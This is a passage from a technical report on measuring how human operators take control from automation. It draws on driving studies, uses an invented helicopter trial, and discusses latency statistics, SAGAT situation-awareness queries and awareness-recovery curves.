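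Subtracting the link delay from the measured latency does not remove the delay's effect on behaviour. *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025) reports that people steering a mobile robot drove it more slowly as the delay grew, with the first significant drop between 200 and 300 milliseconds. A pilot used to a slow link may likewise make a small input and wait to see its effect. The corrected latency therefore applies only to that pilot on that link, and a faster link might change it by more than the reduction in delay.

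### What the driving studies found

The largest body of takeover data comes from cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019), covers 520 takeover times from 4,556 participants. The times average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each is the average for a group of drivers in one experimental condition, so individual drivers vary more widely than the range suggests.

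The 19.79 seconds is also less alarming than it looks, because those drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) discards the value as an outlier and reports that no other condition exceeded 8.7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same studies, which is better evidence of cause:

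| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Looking at a hands-free task instead of doing nothing | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Some request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Sound instead of a visual-only request (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |

The large effect of a handheld device suggests that freeing the hands takes longer than shifting attention. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than those that occupied only the eyes and mind.

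Drivers take longer to resume control when they have more time, because they check the mirrors and adjust the seat first. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to resume control when nothing was wrong. The takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou. Latency without time pressure therefore measures drivers' willingness to hurry as much as their ability, and the 25.7-second maximum does not show how long a driver needs.

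In their review, Liang and colleagues propose an inverted U between time budget and outcome. Outcomes improve as the budget grows beyond the time the driver needs, then decline as it becomes unnecessarily long. The curve is a sketch based on the literature, and they call for experiments to quantify it. Their "outcome" includes comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and past the peak they expect safety to stay high while the driver's experience gets worse. A military programme focused mainly on safety may therefore see outcomes level off instead of declining, unless operators start to dismiss early requests as false alarms.

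### What carries over to military operators

The right skew that Liang and colleagues found in takeover times very probably carries over, since human response times are commonly skewed this way. The delay from having full hands very probably carries over too, since it comes from having to move an arm. Urgency and repetition should have effects in the same direction, though drilled crews may use less of a long time budget than drivers do. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) reasonably expects, but does not show, that the findings on timing also apply to drone operators, with the complication that they generally have more sources of information to process.

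Response times in seconds should not be carried over between driving and drone supervision. In *UAS Integration in the NAS Flight Test 6* (Vincent, Rorie and colleagues, 2021), seven active-duty drone pilots supervised a small uncrewed aircraft on autopilot and steered it away from a real aircraft that crossed its path. Response time ran from the first alert to the upload of the first avoidance command. For intruders without a transponder, the mean was 13.25 seconds when the alert left time to consult air traffic control and 8.00 seconds when it called for immediate action. No pilot lost safe separation. The pilots took this long because they had to talk to a controller, choose a heading and enter it, none of which a driver has to do.

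Live responses were slower than those in an earlier simulation, where the same tasks took 9.42 and 7.12 seconds. Liang and colleagues compared real cars with the research literature and found faster responses in the real cars. There is no standard correction for simulator response times, and it is uncertain whether one should raise or lower them.

Fixed figures from helicopter certification cannot replace measurement. According to the CAA, older British requirements for engine failure were commonly read as assuming a delay of 1 second before the pilot acts in the cruise, and typically 0.3 seconds elsewhere. In US autopilot certification tests, the tester waits three seconds in the cruise after the point where a pilot would recognise the malfunction, an engineer told Avionics News (2021). These figures assume a pilot on board, whereas a supervisor at a ground station may be reading a message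 on another screen.

### Operators who never respond

Before the invented trial, ten pilots who will not take part in it each rehearse one takeover. Response latency is the time from when the request is sent to the pilot's first deliberate input. Eight pilots respond, after 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3 and 4.1 seconds. The other two have not responded when the run ends at the 8-second limit.

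The eight pilots who responded took 2.65 seconds on average, well within the 8-second time budget, but that average excludes the fifth of pilots who never took control in time. Published averages can have the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues warn that the reported means for drivers are too low because they leave out those who failed to react.

Entering the two non-responses as 8 seconds raises the mean to 3.72, but that is only a lower limit, since both pilots would have taken longer than 8 seconds. Their latencies are censored, meaning that the evaluators know only that they exceed the time observed. (Why the pilots did nothing is a separate question, and the error scores have to answer it.)

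Percentiles handle missing response times better because they depend on rank. The median of the ten is 2.75 seconds, however long the two silent pilots would have taken. Eight of the ten had responded by 4.1 seconds. The 90th percentile should be reported as "beyond 8 seconds". If the requirement is for 90% of pilots to respond within 8 seconds, this rehearsal did not meet it, although ten takeovers are far too few to establish the true rate.

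Even without non-responses, a few slow responses can raise the mean considerably. In the smell experiment, the nine drivers who received only a tone had a mean of 3.78 seconds but a median of 2.76. Early responses distort the mean too. In Gold and colleagues' comparison group of five manual drivers, one acted 3.7 seconds before the hazard came into view, and including that driver cut the group's mean from 1.23 seconds to 0.24. Takeovers that begin before their trigger should be counted separately.

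Percentiles are easy to read off when every run lasts the full 8 seconds. When a safety pilot cuts some runs short, the usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of operators who have not yet responded at each moment. The curve starts at 100%. If n operators are still waiting just before a response, the curve drops to (n − 1)/n of its previous height. An interrupted operator causes no drop but leaves the waiting group, so each later response lowers the curve by a larger fraction than it otherwise would.

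To see the effect, suppose a safety pilot had interrupted one of the two silent pilots at 3.0 seconds. The first five responses would bring the curve down to 50% as before, and then:

| Time | Pilots still waiting just before | Event | Estimated share yet to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s | 5 | Response | 40% |
| 3.0 s | 4 | Safety pilot steps in | 40% |
| 3.3 s | 3 | Response | 27% |
| 4.1 s | 2 | Response | 13% |
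| 8.0 s | 1 | Run ends | 13% |

The estimated share of pilots who fail to respond within 8 seconds is now 13%. Deleting the interrupted run would give 11%, and counting it as a failure would give 20%. Here 20% is right, because the rehearsal showed that the pilot did nothing for the full 8 seconds.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate came out too low because the method assumes that interrupted operators would have responded like those still being observed. That assumption fails when safety pilots interrupt the operators who look least likely to respond. Wang and Zhou face a similar problem. They used the method to estimate how long drivers took to stop closing dangerously on the car ahead, and caution that losing track of that car may depend on the traffic situation. Reports of trials with interventions should therefore include both the curve and a worst case that treats every intervention as a non-response.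 If the system passes on the curve but fails in the worst case, the result depends on what the interrupted operators would have done.

The main trial needs separate latency curves for the 24 first takeovers and the 264 later ones, because pooling them would hide the surprised pilots' responses among eleven times as many practised ones. A run is worth continuing if the simulated helicopter survives past 8 seconds, because a pilot who responds at 9 seconds may need an earlier request, while one who is still reading messages at 30 seconds needs a different alert.

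### How urgency produces fast mistakes

Gold and colleagues gave drivers who were busy with a tablet task either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an accident ahead. The drivers with 5 seconds started braking after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with 7 started after 3.10. Latency alone would be a misleading measure of these handoffs, because the drivers with less warning responded faster but checked their mirrors and blind spots less and braked more, and three of the 15 made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. The drivers with 7 seconds also had about a second more left before reaching the accident when they started braking.

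Urgency produced both the speed and the mistakes, because a driver with little time skips checks, which makes the first input earlier and more likely to be wrong. Across studies, this can make short latencies look like a cause of bad takeovers when a tight deadline causes both. When the time budget is fixed, a quicker response may well be better because it leaves more time to act.

An early input can also be wrong because the operator trusted the wrong display. In another of Eurocopter's tests, an attitude sensor drifted until the autopilot disengaged and signalled the pilot to take the controls. The pilots had been trained to compare the main display with the standby instrument before relying on it, but three of the seven started to follow the faulty display anyway. Two of them realised their mistake only when the rotor sounded wrong or the helicopter came out below the cloud. A pilot who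 skips the comparison can move the stick sooner than one who makes it, and would get a better latency score.

The first input also doesn't end the danger. Wang and Zhou studied 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

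Comparing response latencies is fair only between takeovers with the same time budget and similar hazards. Each latency should also be paired with a score for the quality of the inputs that followed.

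## Probing what the operator knows after a takeover

The most direct way to find out what a pilot knows just after taking control is to ask. A pilot can respond quickly and hold a steady flight path without knowing that another aircraft is closing from the left. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), evaluators freeze the simulation, blank the displays and question the operator about the situation, then score the answers against the true state. Mica Endsley developed the technique in the late 1980s, and most of its early users were testing fighter cockpits.

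### The SAGAT procedure

Endsley gives instructions for SAGAT in a chapter of a conference volume, Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*. The main steps are:

1. Find out what the operator needs to know. The usual method is goal-directed task analysis, in which analysts interview experienced operators about their goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information behind each decision.
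2. Turn that information into queries about perception, comprehension and projection.
3. Agree with experts how far off an answer can be and still count as correct. Endsley's example is a groundspeed within 10 mph of the true one.
4. Let the operators practise. Three to five freezes are usually enough.
5. Freeze the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, and blank every display.
6. Ask a random selection of the queries within a fixed time, such as two minutes. Operators should guess if they are unsure, and crew members should not talk to each other.
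7. Score the answers against the simulator's log. Where the log can't settle a query, an expert with full information supplies the correct answer. A query that the operator leaves blank counts as wrong.
8. Restart the simulation. In the invented helicopter trial it restarts with the autonomy flying, because the evaluators take no control-input scores from these runs.

The task analysis takes the most work. For the helicopter, one goal is to avoid hitting anything, and one decision under that goal is which way to turn. The pilot has to know where the power line and the other aircraft are, which side has room, and whether that side will still be clear when the turn ends. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) describes this work as essential for queries that fit the operator and the system. But *Measuring Situation Awareness*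 (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of earlier reviews, reports that the published instructions for the analysis are mostly conceptual. Two teams could analyse the same job and end up with different queries, so a trial report should print the ones it used.

Experts can set the tolerances by asking how wrong an operator could be before the right decision changed. A height error of 30 metres is harmless in cruising flight but could be fatal near a power line.

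Endsley warns that if freezes always follow the same event, operators work out the pattern and prepare for them. Evaluators of a handoff want to know about the seconds after a takeover, but if the invented trial froze only then, its pilots would soon learn when to expect a freeze. The trial therefore adds one freeze per pilot during quiet flight, at a different point for each pilot. These 24 extra freezes also show how well pilots answer when they have had plenty of time to take in the situation.

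Endsley's informal rule is to avoid freezing the simulation in the first three to five minutes of a run, so that operators can first build a picture of the situation. The rule still makes sense at the start of a session, but evaluators can freeze the simulation 5 seconds after a takeover because they want to measure the operator's incomplete picture.

Moens and colleagues recommend 10 to 15 queries per freeze. In the invented trial, the evaluators ask 12 from a bank of 30. If they drew all 12 at random, each query would get about 48 answers over the 120 takeover freezes, but fewer than 10 at each of the five delays. Endsley has found 30 to 60 answers per query adequate for each design in a comparison. As a compromise, the evaluators ask six core queries at every freeze, which gives each core query 24 answers per delay, and draw the other six at random from the remaining 24 queries.

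However, pilots will learn to watch for whatever the core queries cover. Endsley therefore recommends always including random queries from the whole range, since an apparent improvement in one area may only reflect attention shifted from another. If accuracy on the core queries rises during the session while accuracy on the rest stays flat or falls, the pilots are probably focusing on what they expect to be asked.

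### Six queries for the invented helicopter

| Level | Query | Possible answers | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What mode is the helicopter in? | One of four modes | The mode in the flight computer's log |
| Perception | Where are any other aircraft within 2 kilometres? | Marks on a blank map, or "none" | Every aircraft within 20 degrees of its true bearing, and no extra ones |
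| Comprehension | Who has control? | Me, the autonomy or neither | Whose commands the flight computer was acting on |
| Comprehension | Which way could you safely turn now? | Left, right, either or neither | The answer of experts who can see the full situation |
| Projection | If you touch nothing, what will the helicopter do in the next 10 seconds? | Hold its course, turn, climb or descend | What a copy of the simulation does when it runs on for 10 seconds without inputs |
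| Projection | How close will another aircraft come in the next minute if nobody changes course? | One of four distances, or "none nearby" | The distance calculated from the logged positions and speeds |

The queries about mode and control cover different things, because a pilot can be steering while a height-hold mode maintains the helicopter's altitude. A pilot who knows they have control but has forgotten the height hold may be surprised when the helicopter resists a descent.

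Every takeover freeze in this trial comes after the pilot has taken control, so the correct answer to the control query is always "me". Answering correctly is therefore almost no evidence of awareness, although a wrong answer would still be alarming. To address this, the trial includes one more freeze per pilot in the separate block at the end, a few seconds after the pilot hands control back. For half the pilots, the flight computer has rejected the handback, so they are still flying.

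### How queries go wrong

Some queries test details the operator doesn't need. Asking a pilot for the exact rotor speed mostly tests whether the pilot has just glanced at a gauge, when the pilot only needs to know that the speed is normal. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* advises asking only about things relevant to the operator's awareness, in clear terms, with answers that are easy to mark right or wrong. However, evaluators shouldn't drop a query just because it seems unimportant to the operator at the time. As Endsley points out, an operator who has missed a newly arrived aircraft doesn't know that its position matters.

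A query can also give away information. A pilot who has missed an aircraft learns that it exists when asked "Where is the aircraft on your left?" and may look for it when the simulation restarts. The map query avoids this by allowing "none" as an answer, provided that "none" is sometimes correct.

When a trial compares two stations, a query may be easier to answer at one of them for reasons unrelated to awareness. Suppose one station shows height as a number and the other as a pointer on a scale. Asking for the height in metres favours the first station, even if pilots at both know equally well that they are too low to clear a power line. Asking whether they will clear it is fairer. Evaluators can easily check for this problem by giving a few operators the same queries with the displays visible and no time limit. If the operators still do worse at one station, its displays may lack the information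 or present it in a form that doesn't suit the query. The evaluators should find out which before attributing the difference to awareness.

Guessing inflates scores, especially on queries with few possible answers. If a share *k* of operators know the answer and the rest guess correctly with probability *g*, the share of correct answers will be *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. Rearranging gives the correction:

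*k* = (*p* − *g*) / (1 − *g*)

If 70% of pilots choose the right mode from four, and those who don't know choose at random, *g* is 25% and the corrected score is 60%.

But operators rarely guess at random. Suppose that in 18 of 24 freezes the helicopter would hold its course if the pilot touched nothing. A pilot who always gave that answer would score 75% without looking at anything. If the pilots get 19 of 24 right, which is 79%, the score corrected for guessing is 72% if those who didn't know guessed evenly among the four answers, and 17% if they always chose the most common one. A range that wide makes the query nearly worthless. Evaluators can fix this by scripting the takeovers so that each answer is correct about equally often. They should not discourage guessing, because experienced operators fill gaps with reasonable assumptions, and Endsley wants the score to include that skill.

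Queries about change need a different correction, because some people report changes that haven't happened. Collier and Follesø, in the Garland and Endsley volume, adapted SAGAT for nuclear control rooms by asking whether readings such as the level in a pressure vessel had risen, fallen or stayed the same. They counted hits, misses, correct rejections and false alarms, and combined them into a score called A′, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator who says everything is changing gets every hit but also every false alarm, so scores no better than chance.

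Unexpectedly, three of the more knowledgeable participants averaged 0.81 with an alarm list that had stopped updating and 0.62 after it went live again. Collier and Follesø suggest that the live list may have given them too much detail on top of a graphical overview. With three people and several comparisons, this could easily be chance, but such an effect would matter to designers adding information to a takeover display.

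### Other ways to measure awareness

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness after a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Accuracy with the displays blank | Interrupts the takeover |
| Real-time probe | Accuracy and answer time with the displays visible | The operator can look up the answer or put it off |
| Self-rating | The operator's own opinion, usually after the run | Confuses awareness with confidence and workload |
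| Observer rating | An expert's judgement of the operator's behaviour | An operator sitting silently at a screen gives little to judge |
| Gaze | Where the operator looks from moment to moment | Looking at something is not the same as understanding it |

The best-known real-time probe is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts the question when ready, and answers while the task continues. The score is usually the time taken to answer correctly, because someone who already knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should respond faster than someone who has to search.

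Letting operators choose when to answer a question undermines the measurement of what they know just after a takeover. If a question is ready 5 seconds after the pilot takes control, a busy pilot may accept it at 14 seconds and answer at 17. The 3-second answer time gives some evidence of the pilot's awareness at 14 seconds, but almost none of their awareness at 5. Evaluators should record all three times and treat a long wait before accepting as a sign of workload. They can also have a colleague ask the question over the radio, although this may distract the pilot at a critical moment.

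The most popular self-rating is the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), in which operators rate their understanding, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had available. Two of those three concern attention, so critics say SART largely measures workload. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, and that people who perform well may rate their awareness highly even if it was poor.

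Confidence is still worth measuring alongside accuracy, because a pilot who is wrong is more dangerous when certain than when still checking. QUASA, a variant of SAGAT, asks operators how sure they are of each answer. In one study that Moens and colleagues cite, SART scores rose with confidence and fell with accuracy. A handoff trial could add a confidence rating to the control query with almost no extra effort.

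Observer ratings don't interrupt the task, and ratings on one scale agreed with SAGAT scores in a study of 14 people in infantry roles. But awareness is hard to see from outside. Medical observers who rated several non-technical skills often agreed with each other less about awareness than about the other skills. A ground-station pilot who works alone would probably be harder to rate than a surgeon who talks to a team.

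Eye tracking records gaze continuously, so it can show when a pilot first looked at the other aircraft. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies comparing eye movements with SAGAT, or a variant of it, found a significant correlation on at least one measure. Gaze data show at best what the pilot perceived, so they are most useful for explaining wrong answers to the queries.

### How good the evidence for SAGAT is

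Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT, SPAM and their variants across 243 studies. Sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, was 94% for SAGAT, 73% for real-time probes and 64% for SPAM.

The 94% comes from 64 studies that used SAGAT as Endsley intended. Moens and colleagues put the figure at 85.5% across all 152 studies of its sensitivity. Some of the other studies asked questions only at the end, combined all the answers into one score or froze the simulation only once or twice. Judging a method by studies that used it properly is reasonable, but 85.5% may be a better guide to what an ordinary test team will achieve.

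Even 94% probably overstates the chance that a new trial will detect a better display. Small studies usually miss some real differences, so a success rate near 90% suggests that studies that found nothing were less likely to be published. Studies with many queries also have many chances to find a difference on one of them.

Moens and colleagues covered 14 systematic reviews, which described 38 measurement tools and drew on more than 477 separate studies. They call SAGAT the current gold standard and conclude that probes have the strongest evidence of validity but attract the most criticism for usability. This confirmation is weaker than it sounds because, as they acknowledge, all their evidence for SAGAT's validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented the method. Those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many different researchers, which helps, but Endsley still decided how to count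 the results.

That matters most for the claim that awareness predicts performance. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) re-examined 38 of the papers behind Endsley's meta-analysis, which appeared online in 2019. Endsley had averaged only the correlations that were statistically significant or nearly so, which gave a mean of 0.46. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 reported correlations, the mean fell to 0.29.

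Endsley had also given any paper full marks for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations was significant. With 24 participants and a true correlation of 0.29, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. A paper with three independent tests like this would have about an 80% chance (1 − 0.59³) of at least one significant result. Papers can therefore score highly even though most individual tests don't reach significance.

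A correlation of 0.29 still indicates a link between awareness and performance, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness (2026)*, a meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. But at 0.29, awareness scores account for only about 8% of the variation in performance (0.29 squared is about 0.08). A trial therefore needs to query pilots' awareness and measure how well they fly, rather than infer one from the other.

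### Objections to freezing and asking

Critics of SAGAT worry that freezes disrupt the task. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated combat missions. In a third of the missions the pilots knew there would be no freeze, in a third they expected one that didn't come, and in a third they expected one and got it. Neither kills nor losses differed significantly between the conditions. The later meta-analysis found no sign that SAGAT interferes with performance, whereas SPAM caused problems in 40% of the studies that looked for them. Moens and colleagues give the counts as 6 of 15 studies for SPAM and none of 11 for SAGAT.

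The fighter experiment's result is less reassuring than it seems, because only six pilots took part and the analysis treated the 90 missions as independent, which could let differences between pilots hide an effect. Kills and losses are also coarse measures. A pilot who expects a freeze after a takeover might spend an extra second memorising the map before touching the stick, which would barely affect the outcome of a whole mission but could show up in response latency. The invented trial could check for this by truthfully telling pilots, before some of the takeovers, that no freeze will follow.

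Even if operators perform normally when questioned, the questions may affect their awareness by prompting them to remember things they weren't using or by changing what they consider important. Moens and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether this happens.

Another objection is that SAGAT tests memory. An operator who can read the fuel level at a glance has no reason to memorise it, but will seem ignorant of it when the display is blanked. Endsley replies that operators could still answer after five or six minutes of a freeze without signs of memory decay, and Moens and colleagues report that a meta-analysis found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. These findings answer the charge that SAGAT unfairly favours people with good memories, but they don't show that operators need to memorise all this information.

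The right probe for a handoff depends on how soon the operator has to use the information. A pilot with 8 seconds to avoid a power line has little time to look up who has control or where the other aircraft is, so SAGAT is a fair test of whether the pilot knows these things. The pilot can check fuel later, so a real-time probe with the displays visible suits it better.

The most fundamental objection is that awareness belongs to the whole crew and its equipment. In a ground station, a sensor operator may be tracking the other aircraft while the pilot deals with the power line. Marking the pilot down for not knowing about the aircraft would then penalise a sensible division of labour. Researchers who hold this view study how information moves between people and displays, for instance by mapping who knows what and how those pieces of knowledge connect. They also warn that investigators can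 use "loss of situation awareness" to blame an operator for a failure of the system.

SAGAT can measure part of this. Endsley recommends freezing the simulation for every crew member at once, so evaluators can see whether anyone knew about the aircraft and whether the pilot did. If the sensor operator knew and the pilot didn't, evaluators may find the reason in the log of their conversation. Moens and colleagues cite evidence that shared awareness calculated from SAGAT scores predicts team performance. But evaluators can't put SAGAT's questions to the software, and Moens and colleagues found few tools that measure a whole system's awareness. In a takeover, the practical test is whether the information reached the person at the controls in time, so the pilot's own answers remain important even on this view.

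### What to do in live trials

Many military systems must maintain or improve "situational awareness", but operational testers rarely measure it objectively. Green and colleagues, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, give two reasons: testers don't agree on what the term means, and stopping to ask questions conflicts with the combat realism that operational tests need. Most tests therefore rely on surveys, which are quick and don't interrupt the mission. When a requirement doesn't specify what the operator must know, a survey can easily appear to satisfy it. Green and colleagues recommend that requirements for systems meant to improve awareness specify which level of awareness should improve and how, and that testers use objective measures to compare the new system with the old one.

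They suggest moving the queries into a separate simulator session or a short excursion from the main test. An excursion would last less than a day and might use only some of the operators. The mission would be simpler than in the main test, so that testers always know the true situation and can pause to ask about it. For the helicopter, the same pilots could repeat a few of the live takeovers in a simulator that freezes for the queries. This loses some realism but is much better than asking pilots at the end of the day how aware they felt.

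In a 1995 chapter, Endsley mentions a riskier option, questioning one pilot in flight while another takes control, and urges extreme caution. This suits an optionally crewed helicopter better than most aircraft, because the pilot who answers is on the ground. At a safe height, the safety pilot takes control and the ground station's screens go blank. Because the helicopter keeps flying, the evaluators score the answers against the log from the moment the screens went blank. They must calculate the correct answers to projection queries from that logged state, because the safety pilot's steering affects what happens next.

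Testers can also question operators less intrusively over the radio. A tester who plays an air traffic controller can ask the pilot to report height, heading and any nearby aircraft, as a real controller might. Green and colleagues propose a related measure based on "essential elements of information", the facts that commanders ask their units to report. Testers would count how many of the known facts operators reported, how many reports were correct and how long they took. Green and colleagues stress that nobody has validated this measure yet.

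After a live takeover, the pilot's standard report might state who has control, what the nearest hazard is and what the pilot intends to do. Evaluators can check it against data from the range instruments without adding artificial questions. But a missing report doesn't prove that the pilot was unaware, because a busy pilot will sensibly put flying before talking. The report's timing also doesn't reliably show when the pilot understood the situation. As with the spoken callout of who has control, the report belongs in the trial only if crews will also make it in service.

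## Estimating how long awareness takes to return

Awareness recovery time is the time it takes after a takeover for accuracy on the queries to come within a stated margin of its baseline. To estimate it, evaluators need to know the accuracy at several moments. A single freeze 5 seconds after the takeover would give the same score whether the pilot catches up by 10 seconds or is still missing the other aircraft a minute later.

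### Why each takeover gets only one freeze

Freezing the same takeover at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 seconds spoils every measurement after the first. A pilot who has just answered a question about nearby aircraft will look for them as soon as the displays come back. During the freeze, the pilot has also had up to two minutes to think about a situation that was only 5 seconds old, and may have forgotten parts of it. The score at 10 seconds would therefore mix the effects of the first freeze with those of five more seconds of flying.

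The invented helicopter trial avoids this by giving each pilot five takeovers, each with a different delay. The order of the delays varies so that practice and fatigue don't favour any one of them. The curve combines data from all the pilots.

Over repeated takeovers, pilots can still learn what the questions cover. Tan and Zhang, in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers’ Situation Awareness*, asked 30 drivers the same 12 questions after each of 12 simulated takeovers, and accuracy was generally lower in the first two than in the rest. Varying the order of the delays spreads this learning across all of them, so that it doesn't look like recovery of awareness.

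The situation also has to be about equally hard at every delay. After 80 seconds the helicopter has flown 3.2 kilometres and left the power line behind. If nothing else is nearby, the queries get easier and accuracy rises even if the pilot is no more alert. The trial therefore puts more hazards along the route and rotates its events across the delays.

### Fitting the recovery curve

A simple model of recovery is a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

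accuracy(*t*) = *B* − (*B* − *A*) exp(−*t*/*T*)

- *t* is the time in seconds since the pilot took control.
- *A* is the accuracy at the moment of taking control.
- *B* is the accuracy at which the curve levels off.
- *T* is the time constant, which sets the speed of recovery. After *T* seconds, accuracy has closed 63% of the gap between *A* and *B*.

The invented trial fits this curve to four of its six core queries. It leaves out the control query, because its correct answer is always "me", and the mode query, because a pilot can learn the mode from one glance at the display. Suppose the best fit is *A* = 0.45, *B* = 0.85 and *T* = 15 seconds. The last column below gives the approximate 95% sampling error for 24 freezes with four queries each, if all 96 answers were independent.

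| Delay | Accuracy | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.56 | ±0.10 |
| 10 s | 0.64 | ±0.10 |
| 20 s | 0.74 | ±0.09 |
| 40 s | 0.82 | ±0.08 |
| 80 s | 0.85 | ±0.07 |

The curve never reaches the baseline *B*, so recovery has to be defined as coming within a margin *m* of it. The recovery time is then *T* ln((*B* − *A*)/*m*). With a margin of 0.05, that is 15 × ln(0.40/0.05), or about 31 seconds.

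### Choosing a baseline and a margin

One possible baseline is the accuracy of operators who have been in manual control throughout. Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) used such drivers for comparison in *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. A manual baseline shows how much accuracy operators lose by supervising, but it requires extra runs with freezes.

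A baseline that is easier to collect is the same pilot's accuracy long after the takeover, such as at 80 seconds. This works for comparing two stations, but if pilots never fully recover, the baseline includes their lasting loss of awareness. A third option is accuracy at the freezes in quiet flight. Pilots are supervising then and may know less than pilots who are flying, which would lower the baseline and make recovery look faster than it is.

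Suppose accuracy is 0.80 in quiet flight, 0.85 long after a takeover and 0.90 under continuous manual control. The same fitted curve then gives very different recovery times:

| Baseline | Margin of 0.05 | Margin of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet flight (0.80) | 21 s | 15 s |
| Long after takeover (0.85) | 31 s | 21 s |
| Manual control (0.90) | Never | 31 s |

The evaluators should therefore choose the margin and the baseline before the trial. To set the margin, they can ask experts how large a drop in accuracy would be tolerable in a pilot who is already flying. A manual baseline is better for testing whether the autonomy leaves pilots worse off than if they had flown the whole way.

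### How uncertain the recovery time is

The 31-second estimate is much less certain than the smooth curve makes it look. With 96 independent answers at each delay, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 58 seconds. The interval is wide because the curve is nearly flat where it comes within 0.05 of the plateau, so a small error in the plateau's level shifts that point by many seconds. Halving the width of the interval would require four times as many pilots.

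The real interval is probably wider, because the answers are not independent. A pilot who has missed the other aircraft is likely to get every question about it wrong. Some people also score higher throughout, and Tan and Zhang found that differences between drivers accounted for 13% to 21% of the variation in scores, depending on the level of awareness. The evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole pilots. They draw 24 pilots at random from the 24, with repeats allowed, refit the curve and note the recovery time. They repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the recovery times as the interval.

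The trial still shows that these pilots fly with incomplete awareness for at least 10 seconds after the handoff, since their accuracy at 5 and 10 seconds is clearly below their accuracy at 80 seconds. A report should give the accuracy at each delay as well as the recovery time, because the accuracy figures don't depend on the shape of the curve.

The estimated recovery time depends on the size of the trial if evaluators declare awareness recovered at the first delay where accuracy is not significantly different from accuracy at the longest delay. If the scores fell exactly on the invented curve, the estimate would be 10 seconds with 6 pilots, 20 seconds with 24 and 40 seconds with 96, so the smallest trial would make the system look best.

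### What experiments with drivers found

The best-known experiment on recovery time has this problem. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people motorway videos lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and asked them to reproduce the traffic layout and mark each car as slower than, faster than or the same speed as their own. Two groups saw clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times, to keep the final scene equally hard.

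Errors in the number of cars did not differ significantly between clips of 7 and 20 seconds, and errors in their positions did not differ significantly between 12 and 20. The original paper therefore puts the plateau for layout at 7 to 12 seconds, though later summaries often give 7 to 20. Judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The researchers used a strict significance threshold because they compared 15 pairs of clip lengths, so they could have missed smaller improvements beyond 7 or 12 seconds. The viewers were mostly young men from an engineering university who had no other task, and Lu and colleagues warn that real drivers may need longer.

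In a follow-up, *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving*, Lu, Happee and de Winter (2017) fitted exponential curves to the errors in the number of cars. The time constant was about 1.2 seconds with four cars and 3.0 seconds with six, and the error levelled off at about 2% and 7% respectively. They report a good fit, but a curve with three adjustable values will often fit six points well. They also mention that a power law might suit the data better. Because it has a longer tail, it could give a much later recovery time from the same points.

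With time constants this short, a trial can miss most of the recovery if its first freeze comes too late. If *T* were 3 seconds in the helicopter trial, accuracy would close 81% of the gap before the first freeze at 5 seconds. A few rehearsals with freezes at 1 or 2 seconds would reveal this in time to change the delays.

Samuel and colleagues tested drivers who had to resume control in a simulator. The drivers did another task for more than a minute without looking at the road, then took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard (a place where danger might emerge, such as a spot that could hide a pedestrian). Eye movements showed whether they anticipated the hazard. Drivers who had been in control throughout detected nearly 40% more hazards than those who had 4 seconds. The drivers who took over needed at least 8 seconds to match them, according to *Experienced drivers are quicker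 to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016), whose title states that paper's own finding.

People may need less time to regain awareness after shorter distractions. SWOV (2015), the Dutch road safety institute, interrupted videos with a short task and found that people noticed fewer latent hazards just afterwards. The drop did not appear in groups that had 4 or 6 seconds between the task and the hazard.

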